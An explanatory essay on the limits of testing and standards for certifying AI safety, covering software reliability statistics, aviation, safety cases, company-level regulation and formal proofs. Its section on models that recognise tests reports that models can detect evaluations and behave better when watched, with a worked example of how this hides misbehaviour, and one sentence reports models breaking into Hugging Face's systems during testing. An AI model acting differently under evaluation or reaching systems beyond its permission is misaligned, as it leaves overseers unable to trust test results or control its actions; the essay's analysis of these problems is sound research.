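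Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the frequent ones appear first. In one command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures that the software had reached by then, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a new fault, so the tester can't simply count earlier hours of testing toward the repaired version. Retraining an AI model may change far more than repairing a few lines of code.

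For software, a single harsh test can't replace a long one. If a steel tank holds one and a half times its working pressure, engineers can infer that it will hold any lower pressure. But software fails on particular combinations of inputs, so passing a difficult case doesn't guarantee passing an easier one.

A developer's good record gives only limited assurance that its next product will be safe. If a method has produced n safe products in n attempts, and the tester starts with no other information, the chance that the next will be safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe models, there would still be a one in ten chance that the ninth was unsafe. Butler and Finelli of NASA also concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that statistical testing could not establish the reliability such software needs, even when several versions of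 a program check one another.

Common failures are easier to measure in AI than in aircraft because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. The same formula works with requests instead of hours. On a service with 100 million requests a day, 45 minutes without a failure would be enough to show that fewer than one request in a million fails. Showing that fewer than one in a billion fails would take a month.

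Testing is reliable only if somebody notices each failure and future requests resemble the ones in the test, but attackers don't choose their requests at random. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and agreed that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the test set-up can be trusted. For AI, a program that grades millions of answers may miss the dangerous ones.

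They also say they have set no fixed limit on what testers can show, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence. When the evidence falls short, a regulator can reject the system or openly accept a less strict requirement. The second choice is a political decision about acceptable risk, and it is more honest than writing a number nobody can check into a standard.

### How airliners became reliable

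Airliners nevertheless seem to have become about as reliable as regulators require. The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that tests and calculations alone can't explain this. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them for an enormous number of hours, and investigators study each crash so that engineers can correct the cause. A new airliner is similar enough to older ones that their service records are good evidence of how reliable it will be.

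Concorde had neither a long line of similar predecessors nor a large fleet. It flew passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident, but that record looked perfect mainly because it covered fewer than 100,000 flights. One crash in July 2000 gave Concorde a much worse accident rate than ordinary jets.

Small changes to a trusted aircraft aren't always safe, as the 737 MAX showed. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that engineers rightly trust a new design more when it differs little from an old one, but that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

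AI developers gather experience quickly because millions of people use their models. However, they replace those models within months, often with ones that have new capabilities. They could copy part of aviation's approach by making smaller changes and giving each model low-stakes work first. But they would lose time to competitors, and they would learn little from low-stakes work about how a model handles high-stakes work.

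Aviation also learned from crashes that killed thousands of people in total, but society could recover from each one and keep flying. Downer thinks nuclear reactors lack this advantage because there are fewer of them, their designs vary more and a single accident can be intolerable. The same objection applies to learning from AI failures that could kill millions.

### Models that recognise a test

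This arithmetic holds only if a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, since its training data may describe them and an invented scenario often looks invented.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

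Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem is growing. In its system card, or safety report, for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released in November, OpenAI reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. OpenAI also reported that the model scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If the newer model recognises more of the tests, the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

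Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests. In 10,000 tests it will misbehave about 20 times, so the tester will estimate a rate of 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the true rate. If the model recognised every test, the tester would learn nothing about its behaviour in use, even from 3 billion hours of testing without a failure.

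A model may recognise a test without behaving better because of it. Anthropic examined this in 2025 by suppressing patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising artificial situations. Misbehaviour then increased in some tests, which suggests that recognition had improved the results.

Testers can respond by building tests from real requests or by checking a sample of a model's work after release, much as European regulators began to test cars on ordinary roads. These methods work well for catching everyday failures but less well for the worst ones, because no responsible tester would give a model a real opportunity to release a virus or shut down a power grid. Tests of such behaviour will always be artificial, and a capable model may notice that it is being tested.

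### The pace of standards and the pace of AI

EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, took about eleven and a half months to get from the opening of public comments to its citation in the Official Journal. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown during those months by a factor of

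2^(11.5 / 3.6) ≈ 9

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's "50 per cent time horizon" as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes itself. The tasks mostly come from software engineering and AI research, so the horizon does not measure danger or general ability. A model is also far from reliable on tasks as long as its horizon, because it fails about half of them.

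The ninefold figure depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period it covered, which would give growth of only about 3.4 times in eleven and a half months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because one plausible kind of error could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

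Making a task ten times longer doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems, so moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was a much smaller step than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

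Progress on real work may also be slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google had found inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The ninefold figure is therefore a much better description of tasks with easily checked results than of ordinary jobs.

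Some standards stay useful even when the technology changes quickly. The water-pressure test in the steamboat law of 1852 remained useful as boilers changed, and a duty to keep records applies however capable a model is. But record-keeping rules last partly because they require little of the model itself. A list of test questions, or a threshold based on what current models can't do, may be useless within a year.

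Drafters also cannot yet leave the writing of new tests to AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful.

### Standards revised on a schedule

Researchers and policymakers have proposed several ways round these limits, and each helps with different ones.

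| Remedy | Helps most with | Leaves largely unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Revising standards on a schedule | Pace | Specification, rare failures and test recognition |
| Safety cases | Specification, and combining different kinds of evidence | Rare failures, test recognition and the time reviewers need |
| Regulating the company | Pace, and risks that arise before release | Rare failures and test recognition |
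| Mathematical proof | Rare failures and test recognition | Specification and pace |

The simplest way to keep a standard current is to set revision dates in advance. The American boiler code comes out in a new edition every two years, which is often enough for boilers. If the recent trend in METR's measurements continued, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold between editions two years apart, and about threefold between editions six months apart.

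Frequent revision causes problems because a committee needs time to learn whether the last version worked, and companies can't build to a standard that keeps changing. A better arrangement might keep the general duty in law and put the tests and thresholds in an annex that a technical body could change within weeks. The technical body could also revise them whenever a model passed a set level of ability, rather than waiting for a scheduled date. It would then have a great deal of power and little time for public comment, so the complaints about who sits on standards committees would apply to it more strongly.

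### Safety cases

A developer can make its own case for a system's safety instead of following a list of requirements. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute researches them.

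A developer might claim, for example, that a model can't help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, and cite as evidence that it failed 50 hacking tasks. The developer then has to explain why a model that fails those tasks would also fail the others a criminal might try. Feakins and colleagues criticise one proposed AI safety case for skipping this step and going straight from evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

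They also object that AI developers' safety cases usually begin when the model is finished. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its hazards throughout the design, not just because it passed its tests. A proper safety case would also cover earlier decisions, such as which training data to leave out, and would continue until the developer retired the model.

A safety case suits a general-purpose system because the argument can fit the particular model and the way people use it. But it can't make up for missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good development record and a long failure-free test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

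A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case, completed the year before, should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and had rested from the start on the assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

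According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A company that has spent billions on a model has a motive to argue for releasing it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence. That is true if an independent reviewer with enough time and knowledge can reject the case. Without such a reviewer, a safety case has the same weakness as a management-based standard.

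### Regulating the company

Companies change more slowly than their models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose basing the main legal duties on the developer rather than on the model or its use. A law might cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year.

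Many laws instead cover models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training computation is becoming a poor guide to danger, because developers can also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, or by training a small model on a large one's output. A rule based on spending would not need updating each time developers found a new technique. California's law combines computing and financial thresholds, applying its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

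Company-level rules can also cover dangers that arise before a model is released. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing, when a standard that applied only on release would not have covered them. Duties to secure research computers and report incidents apply at every stage.

The European code of practice already places many duties on the developer. The European Commission draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to explain how a developer should divide responsibility for risk, but Boeing's record shows that such practice can fail.

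A company can be well run and still not know whether its model is safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal makes it more likely that someone competent will look for a problem, but it doesn't give them a better test. It also works best while only rich companies can build dangerous models. If the cost falls, or if a small group adapts a model whose weights are public, the spending threshold will miss these developers. The proposal may therefore suit the next few years much better than the ten years after that.

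### Mathematical guarantees

Unlike testing, a proof could in principle cover every case at once. It would then not matter whether a model could recognise tests, because nobody would be relying on a sample of its behaviour.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a way to prove that an AI system is acceptably safe. The method needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification or the probability of harm is below a stated limit. Others can check the proof without trusting the developer.

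For an AI system that controls a chemical reactor, the world model might contain the equations for heat and pressure, and the specification might set a maximum temperature. Engineers understand such processes well enough for this approach to be plausible. But a general assistant affects the world mostly through what people do with its answers, and nobody has equations that describe what people will do.

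Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that to prove a DNA sequence could never harm anyone, researchers would need a far more complete model of the human body than they have. Littlewood and Strigini had raised the same difficulty for ordinary software. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match the real ones. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

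Defenders can reply that a world model doesn't need to be complete, because it can assume the worst wherever scientists are unsure. That makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but it may also rule out so many actions that the system is no longer useful. AI systems can now write long computer-checked proofs, so the work of proving is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. But writing the right specification is as hard as before, and building a new world model for every new use would be slow.

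Proof is more promising for the guardrails around an AI system than for the system itself. *Design for validation*, a paper on aircraft computers, argues that engineers should choose a design partly because they can verify it. It contrasts this with the Airbus A320, which the British authorities certified although they could not fully establish that its software was free of errors. The A320 later had a good safety record, but regulators learned that from its years in service.

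In 2009, Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years, and assumes that the hardware works correctly. Developers could use software of this kind to keep an AI agent away from files and networks it has no permission to use. This is possible because engineers can specify "no access to this file" exactly, but nobody has yet written an equally exact condition for "does not mislead the user".
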